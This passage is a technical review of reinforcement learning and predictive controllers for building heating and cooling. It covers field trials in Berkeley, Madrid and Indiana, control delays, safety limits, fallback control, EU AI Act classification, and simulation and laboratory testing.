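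Replay cannot reproduce these swings. Even a log with the same two-step delay would give little warning of them, because the incumbent's swings shrink by 13 per cent per step. In many buildings the log would not contain the delay. The incumbent may run on a controller close to the equipment, while the learned controller waits for data and commands to cross a network.

Software can easily add ten minutes of delay. In the 2024 testbed comparison, hierarchical predictive control needed minutes per decision, whereas the other two methods needed milliseconds. At the Berkeley office, the team replaced hard-coded sensor names with searches of a structured description of the building. This removed hundreds of lines of code, but in March 2025 the searches took minutes to hours. Zanetti and colleagues conclude that such searches should run once, in advance, with the results stored in a lookup table.

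How much a delay matters depends on the controller's timing and on the building. The valves in the Madrid house took one to two minutes to open or close, but moved instantly in the simulation. Manjavacas and colleagues considered this difference negligible because the controller made decisions 30 minutes apart and the floor heated slowly. They chose the long interval partly to avoid switching the heat pump's compressor on and off too often. But with this interval, a command lost over Wi-Fi leaves the valve in the wrong position for half an hour.

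Engineers can measure the delay by changing a command and timing the first response, with the full software chain running at normal speed. They can then repeat the simulation with that delay and with a longer one. A controller that receives its own recent commands as inputs can learn to compensate for a delay, but only if its training data contain one.

### Occupants and operators

People in a building act on the same rooms and equipment as the controller. When a wildfire broke out near the Berkeley office, operators closed the outdoor-air dampers completely. The MPC malfunctioned because it kept planning to use outdoor air that was no longer available. Its rules also required a minimum flow of outdoor air during occupied hours, which was a sensible protection in normal conditions but impossible to satisfy with the dampers closed. The team added a wildfire mode that sets both the minimum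 and the maximum flow to zero.

Staff at the same office also changed the incumbent controller. In the 2020 tests, the ordinary controls had run the fans at nearly constant speed all year. Facility managers used what they learned from the MPC to add occupancy schedules for temperature, ventilation and operating hours. These changes improved the building, but the MPC no longer matched it. Before the next trial, the team had to make the MPC read the new schedules, let it switch on the rooftop units outside working hours, and replace its sources for weather forecasts and office equipment's electricity use. A controller trained on the 2020 log would have learned from data produced by controls that the staff had since removed.

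Occupants can also create a delayed feedback loop. Underfloor heating warms a room slowly, so a person who raises the thermostat and feels no change may raise it again before the first adjustment has taken effect, much like the strong controller in the delay example. Manjavacas and colleagues report that these repeated adjustments can cause unnecessary heating and make it hard to separate the policy's effects from the occupants'. They advised the Madrid household on how the system responds, but the occupants did not follow the advice consistently.

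Ordinary activities can also produce unfamiliar readings. In the Madrid house, people took showers and left bathroom doors open, so humidity spread to neighbouring zones, which never happened in the original simulation. An analysis of the policy in simulation had found humidity to be among the strongest influences on its commands, so a shower could plausibly change the heating even when no room needed a change. The team added sudden moisture and its spread between rooms to the building model, which narrowed the gap between the simulation and the real house.

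*Control of Renewable Energy Communities using AI and Real-World Data* (2025) argues that controllers should train on unprocessed real-world data because live systems have faults and behave unpredictably. This should help with irregularities already in the log, but the log cannot show how people will react to a controller they have not yet experienced. A live trial therefore needs a record of every manual change, with the time and reason, and a way to keep the affected data out of training. Interviews with operators before the trial can identify rarer events, such as the wildfire procedure, early enough to rehearse them.

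### Lower-level loops and the Indiana house trial

A change to a lower-level loop can cause a supervisory controller to make errors. If a technician raises the gain of the cooled room's valve control from 20 to 40 per cent per degree, a one-degree setpoint change moves the temperature by 0.8 °C in the first step instead of 0.4 °C. In the 2024 testbed, gaps in the information passed between room-level and system-level controllers reduced the hierarchical method's performance but did not affect the other two methods.

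In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) describe such a mismatch in detail. They ran one MPC controller and one RL controller for a month each in an occupied 1920s house in West Lafayette, Indiana. They knew of only 43 days of earlier peer-reviewed field tests of RL in homes. An air-to-air heat pump heated the house, with electric resistance heaters as backup. The occupants wanted 18 °C from midnight to 6 a.m. and 20 °C otherwise.

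Every hour, both controllers planned the next 24 hours using the same simple type of thermal model. The MPC's model stayed fixed, whereas the RL controller first learned to imitate the existing controls from a month of records and then updated its model and priorities every day. The setpoints in those records were mostly constant, so the controller could learn little from them about the effect of the heating. Models trained with some settings predicted the next temperature more accurately but seriously underestimated how much an hour of full heating would warm the house. The team instead chose a version that had a larger prediction error but imitated the existing controls better.

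The controllers planned heating power, but the thermostat accepted only temperature setpoints in half-degree steps. The team therefore rounded the next planned temperature to the nearest step, sent it to the thermostat, and left the heat pump's own controls to reach it. A plan to warm the house from 20.0 to 20.2, 20.4 and 20.6 °C in successive hours would become setpoints of 20.0, 20.0, 20.5 and 20.5 °C, concentrating the heating in one hour.

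The thermostat also used a different sensor from the learned controllers, which measured temperature in the return-air duct, where air from the whole house mixes. The thermostat's own sensor was coarser and located elsewhere, and it switched the heating on and off at different temperatures. It often stopped the heating before the return air had reached the planned temperature. The house then used less energy than the RL policy had predicted, so the mismatch may explain some of that controller's low energy use.

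Replay would miss a mismatch between the power the controller plans and the power the heat pump draws, because the recorded heating power is the thermostat's response to the old setpoints. Engineers can check for this mismatch by changing the setpoint in small steps and comparing planned with actual power. Mulayim and colleagues suggest including the thermostat's behaviour in the controller's model.

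The mismatch may also have affected what the RL controller learned. During the month, its estimate of solar heating drifted below zero, as if sunshine cooled the house. Mulayim and colleagues suggest two possible causes, which the trial could not separate: the controller never varied its commands in order to learn, and the power it planned often differed from the power the house received.

Lost commands can also corrupt the data from which a controller learns while it operates. In the cooled room, opening the valve from 12 to 22 per cent lowers the error from 0.6 to 0.4 °C in one step. If that command is lost, the error stays at 0.6 °C, and a program that records the command as executed stores a false example of the valve having no effect. If one in four such commands is lost, a model fitted to the records will underestimate the valve's effect by a quarter. A lost command does no lasting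 damage to an MPC with a fixed model. Mulayim and colleagues recommend reading back the thermostat's setpoint and discarding any record in which the command did not take effect.

Failures of outside APIs or measurement systems interrupted the RL controller five times, for a total of about seven days. Each failure took a student between half a day and two days to fix, for a total of 2.5 to 10 days of work. The team estimates that installing the system in another house would take six engineer-days with RL and nine with MPC. Similar repairs could cancel RL's three-day advantage, although the MPC had also needed about ten days of maintenance.

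The occupants reported discomfort three times while the RL controller was running. The first report came on the second day, after the controller had let the house become cold. Its initial settings gave almost no weight to temperature, and it corrected this quickly. A fixed rule prevented either controller from choosing a setpoint below 17 °C. The other two reports came on 13 and 15 February, when the setpoint and the measured temperature were both 18 °C, which was then the occupants' stated preference. The controller was meeting its target both times, so only the occupants could reveal that the target was too low.

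The table compares the controllers with the ordinary thermostat control, using 95 per cent confidence intervals. The last row gives the predicted percentage of dissatisfied, a standard estimate of the share of people who would find the conditions uncomfortable. Practitioners usually accept up to 10 per cent.

| | Ordinary control | MPC | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy saving, adjusted for outdoor temperature | – | 18.1% (4.4 to 30.9) | 20.9% (2.6 to 38.4) |
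| Energy saving, adjusted for the indoor–outdoor difference | – | 11.3% (7.3 to 15.2) | 8.0% (4.1 to 11.9) |
| Average indoor temperature | 19.9 °C | 19.1 °C | 18.3 °C |
| Predicted percentage of dissatisfied | 7.3% | 9.9% | 13.5% |

The first adjustment credits a controller for energy it saves by keeping the house cooler, and the second does not. The second adjustment removes more than half of RL's apparent saving and a little over a third of MPC's. It also reverses which controller saves more, but the difference between them is not statistically significant under either adjustment. The ordinary control and MPC data came from the winter of 2022–23 and the RL data from early 2025, so changes in the house or its occupants over those two years could also have affected the comparison.

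These savings were calculated only from days when the system worked. The analysis excluded days with less than 20 hours of operation under a single controller and, for RL, days with communication problems, which left 23 days for each learned controller. Excluding those days is reasonable for comparing energy use, but a safety assessment would have to include them.

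## Hazards, safety limits and fallback control

The days left out of the Indiana energy comparison matter most for safety, because a heating system causes harm when it fails. The harm depends on the system's purpose and on what else protects the people and equipment it serves. Some comfort systems are dangerous only when they fail in bad conditions. Other systems continuously protect a process or the people near it, and dedicated life-safety systems exist only for emergencies.

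### Three classes of hazard

Learned heating controllers have run live in homes in Indiana in winter and in Madrid in spring. In freezing weather, a loss of heating can leave a frail resident dangerously cold and cause pipes to burst. The usual independent protection is a frost thermostat, a separate switch that turns the heating on a few degrees above freezing, whatever the main controller commands. It protects pipes better than people, since a switch set at 5 °C would not turn the heating on for someone in a room at 10 °C. Occupied homes therefore also need a higher limit, such as the 17 °C floor on setpoints in the Indiana house.

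Stored hot water carries a less visible hazard, Legionella bacteria, which cause a severe pneumonia. They multiply in water between roughly 20 and 45 °C and die off at about 60 °C. Operators commonly store water at 60 °C or heat the tank to that temperature on a schedule, with mixing valves to prevent scalding. A hotter tank loses more heat, so a controller rewarded for saving energy will let it cool unless a fixed rule prevents this. Any resulting infections would not appear in the log, which records temperatures and energy use. The Indiana and Madrid controllers heated rooms, so those trials provide no evidence about stored tap water.

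Server cooling protects a process. Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and a densely packed room can overheat within minutes of losing its cooling. Spare cooling units, temperature alarms and the servers' own thermal shutdown provide independent protection, although a shutdown saves the hardware by interrupting the service. Zhan and colleagues tested learned control of server cooling live, for 2,000 hours in a working data centre, which is direct evidence for this use.

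In laboratories and hospital isolation rooms, airflow protects people. An isolation room for a patient with an airborne infection is kept at a lower pressure than the corridor so that air leaks in rather than out. ASHRAE Standard 170, the American standard for ventilation in healthcare buildings, sets the minimum difference at 2.5 pascals. A device with its own alarm usually monitors this difference, and an interlock stops the supply fan if the exhaust fan fails. A learned controller could save a lot of energy by slowing the exhaust, but this could reduce the pressure difference even if the room temperature did not change. Luo and colleagues' live trial in a building with a clinic did not test this risk, because their controller ran the chiller plant and did not control room pressure.

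Smoke control, fire alarms and gas detection are dedicated life-safety systems. In a fire, smoke-control fans extract smoke and keep it out of stairwells while people escape. These systems are idle almost all the time, so a learning algorithm would have little data to learn from and little energy to save. They must also work at the first attempt and, unlike heating systems, have no separate protection behind them. Designers rely on duplicated detectors, backup power, regular tests and manual controls for firefighters. The 206 tests that Khabbazi and colleagues counted concern heating and cooling, so they provide no evidence for learned control of life-safety systems.

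A learned ventilation controller can interfere with smoke control. The EN 12101 series covers smoke-control equipment in Europe. In the United States, the smoke-control standard NFPA 92 distinguishes dedicated systems from those that share fans and dampers with ordinary ventilation. In a shared system, the fire sequence must be able to take control of the fans and dampers from the learned controller immediately. Limits that protect a fan from abrupt changes in normal operation must not slow that takeover. Engineers should test the takeover with the learned controller running.

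### Thirty years without an event

Suppose a harmful event has the same probability *p* on every day, independently of other days. The chance of seeing none in *n* days is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

A month without an event therefore shows only that events occur less often than about once in ten days. To show that they occur less than once a decade, an operator needs about 30 years without an event. A single event in that time raises the requirement to about 47 years.

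The log of an ordinary building rarely covers such a period, and if it did, it would be evidence about the existing controller. A controller that retrains every night, as the hotel project's does, is strictly a new controller each morning. Pooling buildings helps less than one would expect from the total observation time. A hundred houses observed from June to September supply about 33 house-years of data but no test of heating in a frost. A shared software fault could also affect all the houses on the same night.

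Engineers can make the problem manageable by separating the controller's mistakes from the failure of whatever protects against them:

$$\text{harmful events per year}=\text{demands per year}\times P(\text{protection fails on demand})$$

A demand is an occasion when the protection has to act. If a learned controller lets a house become too cold once a year and an independent thermostat fails on one demand in 100, harm occurs about once a century. Three years without a demand are enough to show that demands occur less than once a year. Technicians can show that the thermostat fails on fewer than one demand in 100 by triggering it 300 times without a failure, which takes days on a test bench. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, grades protections that act only occasionally by this probability of failure on demand.

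The multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent. If the controller and the thermostat share a sensor that reads 5 °C too high, the controller underheats the house and the thermostat does not react. A protective device therefore needs its own sensor, and preferably its own wiring and power.

### Penalties and hard constraints

Within the learned controller, the simplest protection is a penalty in the reward, which makes a violation expensive without forbidding it. Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much this protects. They simulated a 192 m² house in Brussels with a heat pump and underfloor heating, and minimised

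$$\sum_k\left(\ell_k+w\,c_k\right)$$

where *ℓ* is the energy used in a 15-minute step, scaled so that 1 corresponds to 0.5 kWh per square metre per day, and *c* is the number of degrees by which the house is outside its temperature limits. The weight *w* sets the price of discomfort.

At low penalty weights, the best-scoring policy was to leave the heating off. Violations then came to 2,390 degree-hours (degrees outside the limits multiplied by hours) per 14-day test, an average of about 7 °C. The energy term for heating the house properly is about 0.3 per step in these units, while the discomfort penalty for leaving it 7 °C too cold is 7*w*, or only 0.14 at the lowest weight of 0.02. A penalty guarantees only that the controller will trade energy against discomfort at the chosen weight, so the designer must have set that weight correctly.

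With a hard constraint, the controller instead minimises energy among the plans that never break the limits. In Liebeskind and colleagues' tests, every controller with such a constraint still broke the limits. The table gives averages over three 14-day tests. SAC (soft actor-critic) is a common reinforcement learning method.

| Controller | Energy (kWh/m²) | Violation (degree-hours) |
|---|---|---|
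| Conventional PI | 2.50 | 59.1 |
| MPC, penalty with *w* = 2 | 2.16 | 6.5 |
| MPC, hard constraint | 2.30 | 4.3 |
| SAC, penalty with *w* = 2 | 2.11 | 13.1 |
| SAC, hard constraint | 2.81 | 7.5 |
| SAC, penalty with *w* = 100 | 3.10 | 3.8 |

Some violations were unavoidable because a test could begin with the house outside its limits and the house had no cooling. In such a case, an MPC problem with hard constraints has no solution and produces no command. Designers therefore allow violations but penalize them heavily, here with a weight of 1,000. If the weight is large enough, the controller plans to keep the house within its limits whenever its model predicts that this is possible, and otherwise comes close to the smallest possible violation.

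That guarantee applies to the plan. As Liebeskind and colleagues point out, it extends to the building only as far as the model and forecasts are accurate. Their MPC had exact forecasts and a model fitted to the same simulated house. A planner that used the rival model of the cooled room, for example, could close the valve and break a limit that its plan satisfies.

The RL version of a hard constraint is weaker still, because it limits the average violation over the training situations. During training, a multiplier *λ* takes the place of the fixed weight and changes according to

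$$\lambda\leftarrow\lambda+\eta\,(\hat J_c-d)$$

where *Ĵ_c* is the estimated average violation, *d* the permitted amount and *η* a step size. Liebeskind and colleagues set *d* to zero. A violation cannot be negative, so the multiplier could only rise, and it reached its cap of 100 in every run. The "hard" constraint had become a penalty with a weight of 100, and SAC trained with that fixed weight from the start had fewer violations.

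Degree-hours are also a poor measure of danger. The best MPC result, 4.3 degree-hours in two weeks, could mean a tenth of a degree for 43 hours or more than four degrees for one hour. A server room can tolerate the first far more easily.

### Filtering each command

A safety envelope works outside the learned policy, by checking every command before it reaches an actuator. In the hotel project, the executed valve position *ā* follows from the proposed position *a* by

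$$\bar a_t=\operatorname{clip}\left(\bar a_{t-1}+\operatorname{clip}(a_t-\bar a_{t-1},\,-10,\,10),\;0,\;100\right)$$

where "clip" cuts a number off at the stated limits. If the valve is at 40 per cent and the policy asks for 90, the envelope passes 50. The starting point is the last executed command, whoever issued it, so the first command after a takeover from the incumbent cannot jump either. Ali and colleagues gave the envelope no adjustable parameters that training could change, so a policy cannot learn to loosen it.

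The limit prevents abrupt moves, but it still allows wrong ones. In the cooled room, the valve is normally 12 per cent open. A policy that commands it to close can move it to 2 per cent in one cycle and to zero in the next without exceeding the limit, and the room then warms to 3.0 °C above its setpoint.

The limit also delays correct moves. A closed valve needs ten five-minute cycles to open fully, with the tenth command coming 45 minutes after the first. Another rule, which holds a position for three cycles and ignores changes below 2 per cent, could lengthen the delay. If the hold applies between successive moves in the same direction, full opening takes two and a quarter hours.

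That delay may be harmless in a hotel bedroom but can matter more in a server room. Suppose a server room is at its setpoint with the cooling valve 15 per cent open when a heavy job raises the heat gain from 0.3 to 1.5 °C per step. Without a rate limit, the valve could open at once to the required 75 per cent and keep the temperature constant. If the valve can open by only 10 points per cycle, the room warms by 2.3 °C over the next 20 minutes. Designers can reduce this warming by making the limit asymmetric, so that a cooling valve may open quickly but must close slowly.

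Shadow operation cannot show where a series of limited moves would lead, because each proposal starts from the incumbent controller's last position rather than the learned controller's own. Ali and colleagues report that the limit rarely took effect during shadow operation.

Once the controller is live, its training data must contain the filtered command instead of the proposed one. Otherwise the data will understate the valve's effect, just as it does when commands are lost. The hotel system therefore stores the executed command.

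### Checking a policy before it runs

An engineer can filter a neural network's commands one by one but can seldom inspect all of them in advance. A decision tree allows this inspection because each path through its yes-or-no tests, such as whether the room is below 20 °C, ends in a "leaf" that holds one fixed setpoint.

An, Ding and Du (2024), in *Go Beyond Black-box Policies*, derived such trees from a learned controller that plans by random search. Given identical weather, the controller had a more than 10 per cent chance of choosing the lowest heating setpoint, 15 °C, and a similar chance of choosing the highest, 22 °C. An and colleagues ran it repeatedly for each of many situations, kept its most frequent choice in each, and fitted a tree to the results.

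They then checked the tree leaf by leaf. If the room is too cold, the setpoint must be above the room temperature, and if it is too warm, the setpoint must be below. The tree for Tucson had 1,646 leaves, and the program corrected 88 that failed the rule for cold rooms. The tree for Pittsburgh had 599 leaves and needed no corrections. An and colleagues describe the result as a 100 per cent guarantee. As printed, though, their algorithm examines a leaf only if all the temperatures it handles are outside the comfort range, so it would skip a leaf that covers 19 to 21 °C if the range begins at 20 °C.

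Even a complete check would guarantee only the direction of the setpoint. The check assumes that the thermometer is right and that the heating responds, and inspecting the tree cannot confirm either.

For rooms already within the comfort range, An and colleagues could only estimate safety, using the learned building model to predict the next temperature. The predicted temperature stayed in range in 94.6 per cent of cases for Pittsburgh and 95.1 per cent for Tucson. The chance of staying in range for one step is not the chance of doing so for a whole day, although they argue that looking one step ahead is equivalent to looking many steps ahead. If each 15-minute step had an independent 5 per cent chance of leaving the range, a ten-hour day of 40 steps would have a 13 per cent chance of no violations. Real violations cluster, so the true figure would be higher. They tested the trees only in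 simulation, for one January in each city.

### Watchdogs and human supervision

A watchdog is a separate program or circuit that hands control to the fallback controller when something goes wrong. The simplest kind acts when a regular signal fails to arrive. This works provided that the watchdog does not run on the computer that has crashed, but it does not detect a program that keeps sending bad commands. Ali and colleagues guard against one such case by preventing their software from starting if a saved network does not match the program, because a network restarted from random values would send meaningless commands while appearing to work normally.

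Other watchdogs monitor results, and their value depends on the threshold. The hotel system withdraws the learned controller when the measured rate of comfort violations reaches 60 per cent. Over a day, eight hours of violations amount to 33 per cent, so a whole night without heating or cooling would not trigger the watchdog. Such a threshold can catch a controller that generally performs badly, but a safety limit must respond to a single dangerous reading.

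In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies recommend failsafe mechanisms that revert to conventional automation or manual control, with defined thresholds for using them. This voluntary guidance is for operators of critical infrastructure, but its definition of operational technology includes building management and fire control systems.

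The guidance also advises operators to limit active control by AI without a person in the loop. Approving each decision is impractical in the hotel, where 104 units on a five-minute cycle would need about 30,000 approvals a day. For systems that act directly, CISA suggests a workable alternative in which a safety threshold, a second sensor or a change of operating state triggers human intervention. Staff then need to know how to run the plant by hand, a skill the guidance warns they may lose if they rely on automation.

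### Taking over from a bad state

A fallback controller with years of reliable service has usually operated near normal conditions. After a failure, it may have to take over with a cold house, a hot server room or a stopped chiller, and its past reliability does not show how it will perform from those conditions.

Suppose a house is at 18 °C on a night when it is −10 °C outside. In the simple room model of the first section, the product *RC* sets how quickly the house cools. This example assumes that *RC* is 40 hours and that full heating can hold the house 35 °C above the outdoor temperature, and it ignores heat from the sun and occupants. If the learned controller leaves the heating off for ten hours, the house cools to 11.8 °C. The fallback then turns the heating fully on, but even when it works perfectly, it needs about 25 hours to bring the house back to 18 °C, so the residents are cold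 for more than a day.

The takeover must therefore happen before the limit is reached. If *d* is the time between the takeover signal and the arrival of useful heat, the fallback has to start at or above

$$T_{start}=T_{out}+(T_{min}-T_{out})\,e^{d/RC}$$

For a minimum of 16 °C and a two-hour delay, which underfloor heating could plausibly have, the house must be at 17.3 °C or warmer when the fallback takes over. At −20 °C outside, the formula gives 17.9 °C, so a fixed takeover temperature chosen in mild weather can be too low in the cold weather the fallback is meant for. However, full heating can hold the house at only 15 °C when it is −20 °C outside, so an early takeover only postpones the violation and the house needs a second source of heat.

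A fallback PI controller may also overshoot after taking over, because on standby it keeps adding up an error that its own commands cannot correct. The simulated heating loop left running overnight in the first section overshot in the same way. The standard remedy is to make the standby controller's output follow the actual valve position, so that control passes over without a jump. This suits a planned handover, but after a failure a preset safe position is a better starting point, because the actual position may be the problem.

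Equipment also adds delays. Many compressors must stay off for several minutes before restarting, regardless of which controller is running. If all 104 hotel units revert at once and open their valves, the chillers may not be able to supply enough cold water. Engineers can find such problems by staging failures from the worst state that the envelope allows, with the protective devices active and staff present.

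### Law and standards

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, and a building control's classification often depends on whether it is a "safety component". *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the definition of that term in July 2026. A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure or malfunction endangers them.

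Under an explanatory recital, systems intended solely for purposes such as performance optimisation, automation or convenience do not fulfil a safety function. Most learned heating and cooling controllers fit that description. However, the second half of the definition still applies, and the failure of an energy-saving controller can endanger people in a frost. Under draft guidance on the act, realistic failure modes as well as the stated purpose can be a reason for high-risk status in regulated products, according to *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* by the law firm Paul, Weiss. An independent frost thermostat would support the argument that the controller's failure does not by itself endanger anyone, but it is unsettled how authorities will treat such cases.

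According to the European Commission, an AI system in the product category is high-risk under the EU AI Act if it meets both of two conditions. It must be a product, or a safety component of one, covered by the EU product laws named in the act, and that product must require assessment by an independent body. Those laws include the rules on gas appliances and pressure equipment. The July amendment moved machinery to a separate track, under which the Commission must add corresponding AI requirements to the machinery rules.

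The act also covers safety components in critical infrastructure, including the supply of heating. *Recital 55*, as reprinted by DATUREX, describes these as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, people or property but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. A learned system that only monitors a district heating plant for dangerous pressure seems to fit this description, but a learned controller that runs the plant seems not to, because the plant needs some controller to operate.

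None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act, such as critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The new machinery requirements must also apply by the later date. A system on the market by the applicable date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. The European Union's recital on this exemption does not make clear whether nightly retraining counts as such a change.

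IEC 60730, the international standard for automatic electrical controls, puts control functions into three classes. Safety does not depend on class A functions, such as temperature control by a room thermostat. Class B functions, such as a thermal cut-out, prevent unsafe operation of the equipment, and class C functions prevent special hazards, such as an explosion in a gas burner. A designer can restrict the learned controller to class A functions and leave the cut-out and burner control to separate certified devices. A wrong valve command from the learned controller then does not disable the device that shuts off the burner.

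## Simulators, laboratory tests and shadow operation

Before a learned controller commands a building's valves, engineers can test it in simulators, on laboratory equipment and in shadow operation. Staff can then approve its commands one at a time, or let it control only a few units.

| Stage | What is real | What is modelled or missing | Faults it can reveal | Result that should permit the next stage |
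|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Controller software | Building, equipment, weather, people | Badly chosen reward, unstable control, reliance on modelling errors | Temperatures stay within limits in many altered versions of the model, some with delays and faulty sensors |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Software and some equipment | Rooms, weather, people | Delays, sticking valves, lost commands | Disturbances die away, and the fallback controller copes with every staged failure |
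| Laboratory room or test house | Equipment and room | Ordinary occupants | Wrong assumptions about how the room stores and loses heat | Temperatures stay within limits in the hardest conditions available |
| Shadow operation | Live data, people, weather, network | The effect of the controller's commands | Missing, late or unfamiliar readings; implausible advice | Inputs match the training data, meters work, and the advice meets targets set in advance |
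| Operator-approved advice | The effect of approved commands | The effect of rejected commands | Constraints that only the staff know about | The building responds as predicted, and staff rarely need to refuse |
| Control of a few units | Closed-loop control of those units | Full load on shared equipment | Instability, wear, complaints | Temperatures stay within limits in difficult weather without extra help from other units |

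The last column is based on engineering judgement. The field has no standard way to evaluate learned controllers, as Ali and colleagues note in describing their hotel system.

### Simulated buildings

Physics-based simulators, such as the US Department of Energy's EnergyPlus, calculate heat flows from a building's geometry, materials, equipment and weather. Engineers calibrate these models by adjusting uncertain values, such as air leakage through the walls, until the simulated temperatures match recorded ones. If the records come from ordinary operation, several sets of values may match equally well, so a calibrated model can still mispredict how the building would respond to new commands.

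Public test suites let researchers compare controllers on the same simulated buildings. BOPTEST supplies each building with a conventional controller, lets the new controller override some of its commands, and calculates the same performance measures for every controller tested. Wang, Mahdavi and colleagues used two BOPTEST cases to test an RL controller that adjusts the balance between comfort and energy use according to the outdoor temperature. Sinergym connects RL programs to EnergyPlus. Good results on one simulated building may not carry over to another. Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues built Building2Building, a large collection of EnergyPlus buildings, because learned policies often fail when a system's behaviour changes.

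Manjavacas and colleagues used Sinergym to train the controller for the underfloor heating in the Madrid house. They trained it on 200 simulated winters, each lasting from 15 November to 15 March. This amounts to about 66 years of operation, which would be impractical to collect in a real house. They added random drift to the weather and occasionally changed a room's setpoint so that the controller would not overfit to a single winter.

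In a pilot study on a smaller simulated house, the team also tested a finished controller on degraded versions of the building, with leakier walls, different windows and aged materials. The average comfort violation stayed close to 0.1 °C in most versions and reached about 0.5 °C in the worst, while energy use rose in all of them. These results are useful to a designer who is unsure how well a house is insulated. But the degraded versions included none of the faults that later appeared in Madrid, which were weak Wi-Fi, missing sensors and damp air from showers.

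Google's Smart Buildings Control Suite combines recorded data with simulators of the same buildings. Goldfeder and Sipple (2024), in *Real-World Data and Calibrated Simulation Suite for Offline Training*, describe six years of records from three buildings in California, the largest with three floors and about 11,000 m². Their simulator divides the floor plan into a grid and calculates how heat spreads from cell to cell. They accept low-to-medium accuracy because detailed models are slow to set up and run, whereas theirs can be ready for a new building within hours. They then calibrate the simulator on data from the building's existing controls.

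In *Evaluating Performance of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Control Buildings Efficiently*, Goldfeder, Trigo and colleagues trained two RL algorithms in one of these simulators on two weeks of July weather. Over the same two weeks, the controllers scored −119 and −115, against −168 for the baseline schedule (scores closer to zero are better). They also beat the schedule in two-week tests that began in August, September, October and November. The two controllers behaved similarly, which the researchers take as a sign that both had found a robust strategy. However, both learned in the same simulator, so they could also have learned to rely on the same modelling error. All the tests were simulated, and the researchers describe trials in real buildings as a critical next step.

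### How accurate a simulator needs to be

Researchers can study modelling errors by using a detailed simulation in place of the real building. *Investigations on the Influence of Model Accuracy in Deep Reinforcement Learning Control* (2024) fitted three simpler models to records from such a simulation and trained an RL controller in each. When tested in the detailed simulation, the best controller from a simple physical model outperformed rule-based control by 7.4 per cent, the best from a neural network by 11.4 per cent and the best from a decision-tree model by 14.4 per cent. A controller trained in the detailed simulation itself was 29.5 per cent better than rule-based control, so modelling error removed at least half of the possible improvement. Results from the neural network and the decision trees were also very unstable, with averages much lower than the best scores. Without the detailed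 simulation to test in, a designer could not have known which versions performed well.

Matthew Kerr and Bianca Howard of Columbia University got a less encouraging result, also in simulation. In *Evaluating Reduced Order Models for Training Reinforcement Learning Agents*, they trained controllers on four simplified models of a commercial building in New York State, then ran each controller for a week in a detailed simulation of the building. The most detailed of the four models represented the external walls, roof, floor and internal walls separately. Only the controller trained on that model learned to follow the required temperature pattern, though within wider limits than intended. The other controllers left the building consistently too warm or too cold because their models misrepresented its thermal mass, the amount of heat its structure can store.

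A later project led by the same two researchers supports a more optimistic conclusion. *How Accurate Do Building Simulations Need to Be for AI-Based HVAC Control?* (Columbia University's Building Energy Research Laboratory, 2025) describes RL controllers trained on four EnergyPlus models of one house. The researchers varied the models' insulation and air leakage so that their rates of heat loss differed by roughly 30 per cent. All the controllers kept the temperature within 1 °C of the setpoint, in simulation and in the real house.

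The claim about real buildings therefore has support beyond simulation, but only from one house, which the laboratory runs as a test facility. All four models described that same house. The laboratory's *Developing Building Modeling Environments for HVAC Reinforcement Learning Agents* describes the wider project as ongoing. An ordinary thermostat can often hold a house within a degree too, so the result shows adequate temperature control but no particular advantage over conventional equipment.

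The result is plausible because a controller that reads the temperature can correct for a wrong rate of heat loss. Suppose the valve in the cooled room of the earlier examples turns out to be 30 per cent weaker than in the simulator. Under the incumbent's rule, *u* = 20*x*, the temperature error then follows

$$x_{next}=0.9x-0.014(20x)+0.3=0.62x+0.3$$

and settles at 0.79 °C instead of 0.60 °C. By contrast, leaving a ten-minute delay out of the simulator hid the growing temperature swings of the stronger controller, *u* = 40*x*. Errors in timing or in the direction of an effect can therefore matter much more than an error in its size.

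The real Columbia house had more thermal mass than the models assumed, so its temperature responded more slowly to heating. This did not impair temperature control, but the researchers note that model accuracy may matter more when a controller has to shift heating to cheaper hours, because that depends on how long the house stays warm. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Buildings* (Prakash, Touzani and colleagues, 2020) reports from a preliminary evaluation that controllers developed under some implicit assumptions can cost twice as much as expected once they run in a building.

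A controller should pass tests in a range of simulators before it moves to the next stage of testing. These should cover the models that fit the logged data, and engineers should add the delays, missing readings and stuck valves they expect on site.

### Hardware-in-the-loop and laboratory tests

Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects real equipment to a simulated building. In the smallest version, only the controller's computer is real, and it exchanges readings and commands with the simulation through the same software and network it will use on site. Larger versions include real valves, fans and chillers. The controller opens a valve, and instruments measure the temperature and flow of the air leaving the coil. A model uses these measurements to calculate the temperature of a simulated room, and the laboratory then heats or cools the air returning to the equipment to match that temperature.

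The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a testbed of this kind, the Intelligent Building Agents Laboratory in Maryland. It has real chillers, ice storage and air-handling units, and uses electric heaters to reproduce the heat from people, sunshine and office equipment. Researchers can run two controllers under the same artificial weather and occupancy, which is impossible in an occupied building. The tests also include equipment behaviour that simulators often simplify, such as how long a chiller takes to start and how accurately a valve reaches its commanded position.

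Real equipment cannot run faster than real time, so these rigs are better for testing a finished controller than for training one. If the valve and network add ten minutes of delay, the stronger controller for the cooled room will cause visible swings within about two hours. Engineers can also cut the network connection or jam a valve at a chosen moment, and repeat the failure until the fallback works. However, the rooms are still simulated, so a controller that exploits an error in the room model will still do well.

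In a Danish laboratory test, researchers first ran a real underfloor heating system under a conventional rule-based controller. They then trained a group of cooperating RL programs offline on data from that run and gave them control. Temperature oscillations fell by 43 to 63 per cent and costs by 14 to 16 per cent, according to the summary of the test in *Real building implementation of a deep reinforcement learning controller* (Silvestri, Coraci and colleagues, 2024).

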